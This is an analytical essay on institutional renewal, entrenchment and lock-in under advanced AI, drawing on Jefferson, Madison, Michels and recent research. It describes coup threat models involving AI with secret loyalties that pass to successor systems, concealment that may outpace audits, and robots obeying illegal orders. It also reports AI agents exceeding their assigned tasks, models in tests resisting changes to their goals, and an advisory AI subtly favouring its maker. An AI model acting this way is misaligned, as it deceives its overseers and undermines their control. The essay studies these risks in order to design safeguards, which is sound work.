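# Institutional renewal, contestability and entrenched power under advanced AI

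## What renewal, contestability and entrenchment mean

Institutional renewal is the replacement or revision of an institution's office-holders, rules or purposes by an accepted procedure. An institution here is a lasting body or set of rules that allocates authority, such as a court, a constitution, a regulator or a company board. Elections, constitutional amendments, fixed terms for judges and votes to reappoint a company's directors all count as renewal. A coup does not, because the people who carry it out follow no procedure that others accept.

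Renewal depends on contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision, office-holder or rule to challenge it with some chance of changing it. A right of appeal to a court that never finds for the appellant does not provide contestability, and neither does an election in which only one candidate may stand. Entrenchment is the opposite tendency, for an arrangement of power to become hard to change. Sometimes lawmakers intend this, as when the drafters of a constitution require a supermajority to amend it. Often nobody planned it, and the arrangement lasts because those who benefit from it hold the money, information or skills on which everyone else relies.

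Some entrenchment is useful, because a bill of rights that a bare majority could quickly repeal would protect few people. Contestability also has a drawback. Each opportunity to object adds friction, meaning the delay, expense and resistance that those in power meet when they must act through procedures and people who can refuse. Too little friction lets whoever holds power arrange to keep it, while too much prevents an institution from doing its work or leaves its members fighting over who should do it.

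### A decision, an office-holder, a system

A taxpayer who disputes a bill is challenging a decision and needs a tribunal with the power to reverse it. Voters who remove the finance minister are challenging an office-holder and need a rival candidate. A legislature that rewrites the tax code is changing the rule itself, which requires an alternative code and enough people able to run it. A country can have plenty of tribunals and elections and still lack an alternative code or the people to run it.

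In an invented case, a national benefits office employs 400 caseworkers to decide claims for disability payments. It buys an AI system that reads the medical evidence, applies the rules and issues a decision with reasons. The system is faster than the caseworkers and makes fewer mistakes. Over six years the office lets the caseworkers go, closes its training programme and stops updating the manual they worked from, because the supplier now maintains the rules in software. Claimants keep every right they had, including the right to appeal to a tribunal, which hears each case afresh and overturns a fair number of the system's refusals.

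Then a newly elected minister decides to get rid of the system because it consistently underrates illnesses whose symptoms come and go. The law allows this, and the contract has a termination clause. But if the minister ends the contract, nobody will be able to decide claims the next month. The old caseworkers have found other jobs, the people who could train new ones have retired, and claimants who live from one payment to the next cannot wait two years. So the minister keeps the system and asks for improvements, and the supplier, knowing that the office depends on it, sets the price and the timetable. The arrangement is entrenched even though claimants can contest decisions and voters can replace ministers.

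Successful appeals do little to reduce this kind of entrenchment. If the system wrongly refuses 5,000 people a year and 1,000 of them appeal and win, the other 4,000 still don't get their money, and next year's claimants face the same software. Appeals may even help the system last, since every corrected refusal leaves one fewer person with a reason to campaign against it. The office entrenched the system unintentionally, through a series of sensible savings. Entrenchment of this kind also comes in degrees. If the office had kept forty caseworkers deciding a sample of claims by hand, the minister could have rebuilt a department around them, slowly and at some expense.

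### Lock-in

Lock-in is a much stronger condition than entrenchment. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how long institutions run by AI could last, a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are roughly those that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition, as is a wave of space settlement in many directions if it makes coordination among the settlers permanently infeasible.

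The benefits office falls far short of this. A government with ten years and enough money could rebuild it, and the last caseworker's departure would leave an observer about as uncertain as before about how officials will decide claims in the year 2300.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the idea of lock-in to classify catastrophes. He holds that humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, including extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. He describes lock-in, in words that *AGI and Lock-in* quotes, as making key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change".

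That wording is closer to ordinary speech, but it doesn't specify for whom change is impossible. Suppose a state's AI officials have full legal power to amend the constitution but were designed never to want to. One could call change easy, because the officials could make it tomorrow, or impossible, because they never will. *AGI and Lock-in* rejects Ord's wording because applying it requires first settling which entities count and what options they have. Defining lock-in by prediction avoids this problem. The constitution in this example will almost certainly stand, so it has locked in.

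The predictive definition has a drawback, which the essay concedes. It counts a ruler who rashly fixes his current best guess about the good society forever as having locked it in, but it says the same of a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, even if it remains open to doing so. This difference is most of what matters to anyone who cares about contestability, because members of the thoughtful society can still object and win. It therefore helps to use "lock-in" for how predictable an outcome has become and "contestability" for whether the people affected could alter it. The two can coexist. The essay describes institutions that are stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting, so that the procedure lasts while its results stay open. It considers such institutions plausibly a good thing to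 build.

The essay's other central term is artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI advanced enough that someone could build a system to do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. The essay's claims about lock-in over millions of years assume AI that meets this demanding standard. Entrenchment does not require AGI, since the benefits office became entrenched with a system that could do only one job.

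### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

The classic discussion of the trade-off between renewal and stability dates from the founding of the United States. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789 written while the French were drafting a constitution, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. The earth, he wrote, belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce but do not own it outright. He reasoned that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies, so he has no natural right to charge his debts to whoever holds it next. Jefferson thought the same limit applied to a whole generation, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

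He then worked out how long a commitment could last. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. They could bind themselves for 34 years at 21, for 33 at 22, and for only one at 54. Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looked instead for the date at which a majority of the adults who made a commitment would be dead. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the naturalist Buffon to model a society of 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 were over 21. He calculated that half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. In a population of constant size, people who had no say in a law would also make up half the adults living under it after roughly 19 years.

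Jefferson began with public debt and went on to constitutions and ordinary laws, all of which, he held, expire naturally after 19 years. To enforce them longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He anticipated the objection that a later generation can always repeal what it dislikes. A power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date, he answered, only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment, and it cannot do so under any form of government. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. These obstacles protect a law that stands until somebody repeals it, but the defenders of a law that lapses unless renewed have to overcome them. A modern sunset clause, under which a law or power expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, shifts the burden in this way.

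Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but objected to it for each type of law in turn. He argued that a constitution coming up for revision so often would lose the prejudice in its favour that comes with age, which he considered useful even to the most rational government. Periodic revision might also create factions that would otherwise never form. If the nation failed to agree on a replacement in time, it would have no lawful government.

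Madison disputed Jefferson's principle that one generation cannot bind the next to its debts. The dead pass on improvements as well as burdens, he argued, and the living owe something for the improvements they enjoy. A war to repel a conqueror also benefits people not yet born, and Jefferson's limit of 19 years may be too short to pay for it. Madison's objections to letting ordinary laws expire were practical. Most property rights depend on statute, so each expiry would bring a violent struggle between those who wanted the old rules back and those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would lose their reverence for obligations that kept lapsing, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewd and enterprising over everyone else.

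Madison's best argument starts from Jefferson's own premise that obstruction in the legislature makes repeal a poor security against oppression. If so, it makes re-enactment an equally poor security against anarchy, because a faction strong enough to block the repeal of a bad law can also block the renewal of a good one, which under Jefferson's scheme would then lapse. Neither man could win this argument for laws in general, because the answer depends on whether it would be worse for a bad version of a particular law to survive or for a good one to lapse. That will differ between, say, an emergency police power and the law of inheritance.

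Madison relied on tacit assent instead of expiry, inferring that people accept a law if they don't positively dissent from it. He argued that without some such doctrine, a law would not bind anyone who came of age after it was made, and even majority rule would need everyone's express agreement. The argument has force, but it depends on contestability, because silence is evidence of assent only where people could object with some prospect of success. Ministers might leave the AI system in the benefits office alone for thirty years without any of them approving of it. Madison admitted that tacit assent could be dangerous, but thought wise plans of government could remedy that more easily than the evils of expiry. He also said he would be glad to see the United States proclaim Jefferson's principle, as a curb on unjust burdens that the living might place on their successors.

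### Michels and the indispensable leader

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who studied European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War, raised a difficulty for both sides of this argument. People may hold every formal power of renewal and still be unable to use it. *Oligarchy*, a selection from his book *Political Parties*, examines organisations founded on a belief in equality. Michels reasoned that if a few people came to rule even there, the cause must be organisation itself.

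Early trade unions kept tight control over their leaders. The head of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. Many English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. As the work came to involve law, finance and parliamentary procedure, unions turned to trained, salaried officials. Members could dismiss these officials but could not quickly replace them. Michels considered this indispensability the leader's main source of power, and he showed how leaders exploited it by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a disagreement with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy". His claim that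 organisations tend towards rule by a few is known as the iron law of oligarchy.

Michels's unions closely resemble the benefits office, because their members, like the minister, had no substitute. The similarity is also a reason not to attribute too much to the machine, since the office could not have replaced 400 human caseworkers between March and April either.

It is doubtful how far this should be called a law, since Michels argued from cases that he picked himself. May, in *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, even reads him as taking a favourable view of how organisation and democracy fit together, and some passages give this reading some support. Michels thought that education increased people's capacity to control their leaders, called democracy the least of evils, and compared democratic movements to waves that break on the same shoal and are always renewed.

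*Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested Michels's iron law statistically on volunteer-written wikis, where it should have been less likely to hold. The study used every edit from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, and tracked how the role of administrators, who hold formal authority, changed as each wiki grew. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, the odds of a wiki gaining a new administrator were 19% lower. Administrators in larger wikis also did more of the administrative work and deleted more of what experienced contributors wrote. Shaw and Hill read this as strong support for Michels on average, but note that some wikis looked more robustly democratic than others, so the results fit a strong tendency with exceptions better than an iron law. These are correlations among hobby projects,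 and the study measured how often new administrators were appointed, not whether members could remove the old ones.

### Why AI reopens the question

Jefferson used a mortality table to work out how long laws should last, and Michels described officials who led movements whose strength lay in the number of their members. Both men assumed that power belongs to people who grow old and who need many others to act for them. AI may weaken both assumptions, since software need not age and could do work for which rulers have so far needed willing soldiers and clerks. AI may also change faster than legislatures can revise the laws that govern it.

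People disagree widely about what to expect and what to do. Some fear that AI will let a few people seize power and keep it, because they will no longer depend on supporters who could desert them. Others think power will pass to AI systems without any seizure, as firms and governments replace human work one task at a time. More hopeful observers think institutions will eventually adapt to AI, as they have to earlier disruptive technologies. Advocates of lasting central authority argue that even one occurrence of some catastrophes would be too many, and that only a power that nobody can easily remove could reliably prevent them. Their opponents would keep all power temporary and open to challenge, and accept that this will bring delays, quarrels and the occasional loss of a good rule.

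## The view that AI will let a few people take and keep power

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders and to pay for them. Soldiers and police supply the force, officials run the courts and collect the taxes, and workers produce the wealth that the officials tax. Any of these people can refuse. Troops may disobey a general who orders them to surround parliament, and civil servants may stop working for a president who cancels an election. Some people fear an AI-enabled coup, in which a very small group seizes power by using AI in place of human supporters. They think that rulers' dependence on other people has done much to protect the public, and that AI could end it.

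Dean Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a historical version of the argument. Ball leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, and his essay launched the team's blog on 20 August, though he presents the views as his own. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he earlier helped shape the Trump administration's first AI policies and has often criticised both the industry and the government.

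In Ball's account, the modern state grew out of long bargaining between the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. The people had a say because power depended on their labour. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that political leaders have "nothing to support them but" opinion. Ball thinks this may stop being true. Autonomous machines could let a state use force without willing soldiers, the output of data centres could replace wages as the source of its revenue, and software could run much of the bureaucracy. Rulers would then have little reason to bargain with the public, even if everyone kept voting.

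A state's dependence on its soldiers and its dependence on its taxpayers may end at different times. A state with robot soldiers still needs its workers if it is funded by income tax, and a state funded by data centres must keep its troops content if they are human. Control of force may be enough for a coup, however, because the new ruler can deal with the taxpayers afterwards.

Ball takes his remedy from Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" alone could hold back people who want power. The American founders tried to set ambition against ambition, and Ball likewise wants a balance in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest. He doesn't want extreme decentralisation, because a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly out of balance. This position is convenient for someone at a company that sells access to powerful AI, but that doesn't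 make it wrong. A larger problem is that Madison's rival office-holders each needed human followers. If AI lets one of them do without followers, somebody has to create checks on that person's power deliberately, and Ball's essay offers principles for doing so but few mechanisms.

### The conditions for an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the mechanisms in much more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They assumed AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered AI far short of this level, but noted that many researchers and company leaders thought it could plausibly get there within five or ten years. They estimated that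 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if such systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

The argument relies on few other assumptions. It applies to both democracies and autocracies, and whether one AI company leads or several do, although the danger is much greater with one. It also does not depend on whether developers solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals that people intend for it. If they solve it, a leader could make AI pursue his own goals. If they fail without realising it, he might stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal, and later lose power to it.

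Dictators have always had to keep their closest allies satisfied. After a coup, a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace even those allies, and researchers at Forethought think such a ruler might hold power indefinitely. They identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely, each of which favours different people and calls for different safeguards.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

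Heads of state and senior officers are best placed to obtain a loyal AI workforce, because the law already entitles them to give orders. A chief executive could obtain one inside a company. For a leader to take power this way, AI would have to do enough of the institution's work that human refusals no longer mattered, and obey the leader even when that meant breaking the law.

AI could let a few people take power even if nobody planned a coup. In one scenario from Forethought, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state is the formal commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him, so the designers train them to follow both him and the law, without settling which takes priority. This does no harm until he gives an illegal order. Robots would not have to make up the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a successful coup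 by persuading the rest not to intervene or preventing them from doing so.

One objection is that armed forces adopt technology slowly, because existing suppliers resist competition, procurement takes years and officers distrust what they don't understand. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, raised this in December 2025, Hadshar said that the slowness made her more worried. An army with little practice in vetting AI might delay for years and then rush under the threat of war. She cited the Manhattan Project, which took four or five years, as evidence that governments can move fast when they feel threatened. Her answer is only partly convincing, because slow adoption also means that more human soldiers are still serving when the crisis comes. The army would have to replace many of them with AI during the rush before a leader could ignore the rest.

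Forethought recommends preventing this kind of coup by training AI to follow the law and dividing control of military systems so that no single person commands enough of them to seize power. Orders could pass down through human officers who each control a small group of machines, or a large group of machines could act only if several senior officials approve and perhaps only if a court does not veto it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens and fitting them with a remote off-switch that the AI cannot override.

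Following the law is hard for an AI when a president and a court disagree about what the law means, because someone must decide who is right. The AI could try to infer what the people who wrote its rules intended, but that would give those people a power that nobody else could inspect. It could defer to a committee or a supreme court, but that body could then use the AI to stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore judges who baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature, whereas machines trained to defer to judges would obey them. The AI could also interpret the text for itself, but somebody might find a loophole. Forethought does not completely trust any of these methods, and recommends testing the rules on an enormous range of cases, including absurd ones, before anyone deploys the AI. Testing would catch some failures, but it is a weak substitute for the unwritten judgement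 that human soldiers and officials bring to a constitutional crisis.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies most likely to benefit, because their companies build the systems, but government officials, senior employees and foreign states might also try to create secret loyalties. The danger grows once AI systems build their own successors, because each generation could pass the loyalty to the next until a company supplied affected systems to the government or the army. Inspecting the systems at the time of purchase might be too late, since the loyalty could have been introduced years earlier.

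For this to work, the loyalty would have to go unnoticed by both colleagues and auditors. When Davidson and his co-authors were writing, researchers could already train AI to hide its intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took so much technical work that nobody could easily have slipped a secret loyalty into a prominent system. The authors expect this protection to weaken if AI replaces the human developers who might notice, or if one company's technology becomes too advanced for outsiders to inspect competently. They accept that detection methods will improve too. The danger from secret loyalties therefore depends on whether detection keeps up with concealment, and on whether auditors have AI nearly as good as the company's. Auditors also need the company to give them access, however good their detection methods are.

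The main safeguard is an audit for hidden objectives. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's inner workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. Companies should also divide development among separate human teams, have several people review all the code, and design security measures that constrain the chief executive as well as junior staff. Armed forces should buy from several suppliers so that no one company could turn the whole force against the government. This precaution fails if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their products.

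### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also seize power through exclusive access to the best AI. The group might be company executives, or a president or general who demanded access on grounds of national security. They could use the AI for better propaganda and legal strategy in an otherwise conventional takeover, or to hack existing military machines. Forethought also describes a secret programme in which AI designs new weapons and automated factories build them. This is the most speculative route, since years of military research would have to take months and the factories would have to go unnoticed until it was too late to stop them.

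Exclusive access requires a wide gap between the leading AI project and its rivals, and another inside the project between its leaders and everyone else. Forethought gives several reasons to expect the first gap. Training costs are rising, automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, and a government might merge rival projects for security. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, which suggests that few projects compete for the lead, though still more than one. The second gap could open if a company withheld dangerous systems from the public and then from most of its staff, while AI replaced the researchers who would otherwise have needed access.

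Much of this narrowing would happen for good reasons. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that restrictions made in the name of safety are letting a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier. He wants a research commons with enough money and computing power to compete, though he doesn't ask for openness at all costs.

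Forethought proposes sharing different AI abilities with different groups. Developers should normally make strategic and general intellectual skills public. They should give hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems, and share the ability to do AI research with their own employees and with auditors. Weapons research should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it. In every case, Forethought strongly advises against leaving a dangerous ability with one actor. Sharing such a system with auditors, government experts and legislators from rival parties makes a coup much harder without giving terrorists access. This safeguard can also work before anyone suspects a plot.

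Forethought acknowledges the objection that a powerful leader could remove any of these safeguards. It replies that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but that holds only while the supplier can resist a state able to pass new laws or nationalise it. Forethought also hopes that powerful people will support limits now because nobody knows who will later be in a position to seize power, though this won't persuade a leader who already expects to win. Its most persuasive reply is that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards first.

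### Power without a coup

Hadshar has since put more emphasis than Davidson on slower routes. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she describes how seizures of power, economic change and damage to people's understanding of events could reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and confusion about events makes both easier to gain. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts corporate capture of governing bodies as a form of political disempowerment, along with coups and democratic backsliding.

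The economic part of Hadshar's argument is about labour. Even poor people can withhold their work, and nobody can confiscate their ability to work. If AI could do everything of economic value, strikes would lose their force. Money would also become easier to turn into labour, she told 80,000 Hours. A billionaire with a large project has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI.

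Governments might lose a reason to care about their citizens as well. Hadshar compares a state that relies on revenue from AI companies to one that relies on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other established democracies. Or it may be because Norway still depends on ordinary taxpayers for most of its revenue, in which case a state funded almost entirely by AI would have no such protection. There are too few cases here to tell which explanation is right.

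Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but people who live on state payments have no labour to withhold if the state mistreats them. Her interviewer objected that democracies already give the vote to retired and unemployed people, and that citizens who struggled for that right would not let anyone remove it. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably keep elections, but she worries that they would stop deciding much. Parties might use biased AI to help choose candidates, who would then compete to offer the largest payments, while a few wealthy people settled foreign policy and investment among themselves.

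Her article for 80,000 Hours gives an invented example. In the early 2030s, a US president wants to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. A council that oversees AI development presents economic forecasts that predict national collapse if he does. The council's own AI runs on the company's technology and subtly favours the company's interests, but nobody outside has AI good enough to detect this. The proposal to block the merger fails, although nobody has halted an election or sent in troops. The president is in much the same position as the minister who could not replace the benefits office's software, except that his advice also comes from the supplier.

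### Why the losers might not stop it

Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are rich and powerful now, so one would expect them to resist. Hadshar considers this a serious objection. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she gave two main reasons why they might fail, speed and confusion, and later added distraction.

Courts, laws and social norms developed over centuries at human speed. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, power could shift before legislators agreed there was a problem. Hadshar accepts that institutions would probably respond in time if the world kept changing at its present pace, so this part of her case depends on the forecast of rapid change.

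Confusion could matter even if change came more slowly. Outsiders may not know which company has the best models, who controls the most computing power or what deals companies have made with governments. Wealthy people who are used to ordinary lobbying might not recognise when they were losing influence for good. Powerful actors could also deliberately mislead outsiders. Hadshar's interviewer doubted that people would believe what an AI system told them about its own maker. Hadshar answered that journalists and judges may have to use AI once there is too much information to read without it. She conceded that AI could make fact-checking cheaper and better, but she expects the best tools to go to those who already have the most money and data.

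War, unemployment or the question of whether AI systems deserve rights might also distract the public from the concentration of power. Voters afraid for their incomes might demand higher payments without thinking to ask for stronger checks on the people who pay them. Others might simply accept money, since anyone who owned capital could become very rich.

These explanations are plausible, but together they could account for almost any failure to resist, and Hadshar has no way to estimate how often resistance would succeed. Some of her remarks suggest that it could. She thinks manual workers may become more valuable while AI can do office work but not physical work, which would give them a chance to demand stronger institutions. AI tools might also help large numbers of people organise faster than ever before.

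### Rival companies and wider access

Competition between AI companies is probably the best reason to doubt that one group will take control. Companies with equally capable systems could inspect one another's products, and none could quickly overpower the rest. Forethought largely accepts this and opposes merging American AI development into a single project unless other risks make that necessary. Nobody outside a single project would know enough to audit it, and the government would depend on one supplier for all its AI.

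Competition between AI companies does less to stop a head of state from taking power. Even if five companies were evenly matched, a president could buy military AI from all of them and require each to make its systems loyal to him. All five would have to refuse to stop him, and any company that agreed might win the whole contract. Hadshar also accepted, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that the executives of several equal companies could together hold far too much power.

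Another hope is that powerful AI will spread. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours lists several ways this could happen. Developers might find that letting a model compute for longer on each question brings better returns than expensive training, which would allow more companies to reach the frontier. Rapid self-improvement might never begin, or might stop early enough for other developers to catch up. Commercial competition might lead companies to keep offering better models to ordinary customers.

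Against this, Forethought points out that public releases lag behind what companies use internally, and a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability if progress accelerated. Even with no delay, a person who runs one copy of a model has far less power than a company that runs a million. Wider access would make exclusive access less likely and might help outsiders find secret loyalties, but citizens with excellent AI advisers could still face an army that obeyed one man. Wider access also has drawbacks. Ball cites the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries. He concludes that decentralisation cannot solve every problem, since some dangers don't begin with a malicious person.

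### When fear of a coup becomes a reason for one

Someone may seize power because they believe somebody else is about to. In another invented scenario, from Forethought, Dr Nathan Reeves runs the US government's only advanced AI project in 2030. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has his AI workforce make all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He may believe throughout that he is preventing something worse.

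Sensible safeguards can create a milder version of the same problem. Hadshar pointed out that a well-meaning company might build a secret loyalty into the systems it sold to a government, so that it could disable them if the president tried to stage a coup. An audit that prevented companies from taking over would also remove this check on the president. Close government supervision of AI companies restrains executives but may help officials abuse their own position. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked whether such measures stop power from concentrating or only change who ends up with it.

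The hidden switch is a poor solution even if the company can be trusted. The public could not know when executives meant to use it or challenge their decision, so it would replace one uncontestable power with another. A company could achieve some of the same protection openly, through contract terms that forbid the government to use its AI in a coup and that legislators and judges can read. Forethought recommends combining such terms with audits of the companies, so that the government and the companies limit each other. But one side may have to accept its limits first and trust the other to follow.

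## The view that power will drift to AI systems

The slower routes to power that Hadshar describes still leave some people in charge. On another view, nobody stays in charge, including the rich, because firms, governments and households each hand work to AI for ordinary reasons of cost and quality. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their term for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of power. This loss requires no sudden jump in what AI can do and no plot by people or machines.

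Societies serve their members partly because people deliberately push them to, as when voters remove governments, workers strike or customers boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that rulers have always depended on other people, and that economies and cultures have always needed people to run them. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

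### Why the economy, culture and the state have served people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP). About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. People can buy coffee because other people grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyers earn wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. If AI can do the rest as well, wages will no longer be the main way money reaches consumers, and firms will have less reason to make what consumers want.

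Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed the shift of power to AI systems. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Workers also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire instead of using AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so a period of good wages would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

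People might at first be richer than ever while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though total output is still growing.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. Many harmful ideologies have flourished, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and respond to most of what circulates, an ideology could spread among them however badly it served people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines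 of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was slight, and people did most of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them. The case therefore shows how easily AI can reproduce a pattern, but not that culture can spread without people.

People who fear coups already assume that states have needed taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that states have also needed officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. If AI drafts statutes, interprets them and decides cases, the law may become too complex for anyone to follow without more AI. Governments have strong reasons to allow this, because AI works all night, takes no bribes and builds no rival power base, and a country that refuses it may fall behind its neighbours. The outcome differs from a coup because politicians lose influence as well. They would still sign the laws,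 but on advice that neither they nor their staff could assess.

### How failure in one part spreads to the others

A healthy state might try to correct a failing economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem into politics, because officials would gain economic leverage over the voters who are supposed to control them. If governments regulated AI-made culture, they would gain power over how citizens understand the world. Giving voters more direct control of the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

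Influence can also run from a part of society that serves people badly to one that serves them well. The argument's example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway legislation and public attitudes. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking against the industry's wishes, which weakens the example. But those governments answered to human voters and paid for the care of human patients, and the drift argument is about what happens when such ties weaken.

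*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how the loss might happen inside a government department. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, more serious dangers. In this account, AI systems that choose what officials see will favour events that provoke strong emotions, and officials will feel pressure to respond at once. Human deliberation then seems too slow, so they bypass it. Analysts who worked on long-term problems move to emergency work or leave. After this has happened enough times, nobody has the skill to contest the AI's recommendations, and delegating even more seems the only sensible choice. The benefits office lost its caseworkers in much the same way, but without a crisis.

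Sahoo also warns that procedures for objecting can make things worse. Suppose a department keeps a public register of complaints about AI decisions, but AI auditors review the complaints and almost none succeed. The register may make people more willing to accept the decisions, even though it doesn't make them contestable.

His mathematical model is much weaker than this description. Each year, an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations is multiplied by 1 − 0.08D − 0.09U, where D is the share of decisions it delegates and U is 1 if its own judgment goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegated everything and exercised no judgment would lose 17% of its capacity each year and have about 16% left after ten years. In Sahoo's simulations, capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years at these rates, 8 to 12 at faster rates and 40 to 50 at slower ones. Ordinary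 safeguards, such as a register for challenging decisions, delay this by five to ten years but don't prevent it.

But the equation has no term that would let capacity grow. An institution in this model can never hire or train anyone, so its capacity can at best stay constant. The conclusion that ordinary safeguards only buy time therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Sahoo reports that capacity recovers under his full set of reforms, but the equation alone cannot produce a recovery.

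Those reforms would deliberately add friction by protecting budgets for long-term work from being diverted in a crisis and by reserving some decisions for people, even when people decide more slowly and less well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI to support human participation. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value forgone by obeying it, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the drift.

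Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical scenario. No society has yet run without human labour, so the claim that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed human labour rests on historical comparison and reasoning about incentives. Researchers can already study parts of the mechanism, including whether AI systems might come to shape their own successors.

### In what sense AI systems could be an elite

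A self-perpetuating elite selects its own successors and controls the means of its removal, as when a party leadership fills its own vacancies and counts the votes at its own congress. AI systems do not currently fit this description, because the companies that own them can switch them off or replace them.

AI systems might become an entrenched elite without wanting to. A system on which everyone relied would be as hard to remove as Michels's indispensable union officials. If people also needed AI to tell them whether the system was working well, they would struggle even to make the case for removing it. One generation of AI could influence the next by supplying its training data or by doing the research used to build it. Such an elite would not need a common purpose or any awareness of being an elite. In artificial test settings, researchers have found that some models act in ways that would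 prevent people from changing the models' goals.

### Beliefs that circulate between users and models

Developers train language models on what people write and prefer. People take advice from those models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked whether this loop could entrench beliefs until the alternatives disappear. They use "lock-in" more narrowly than the definition given earlier, to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

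In the formal model, members of a group repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each time with some random error. Each would approach the truth if left alone. In the main example, one AI system pools the stated beliefs of N − 1 users and reports the result to all of them. Each user treats the report as independent evidence even though it includes his own opinion, so he counts that opinion twice. His inflated confidence enters the next pool, and the other users count it again.

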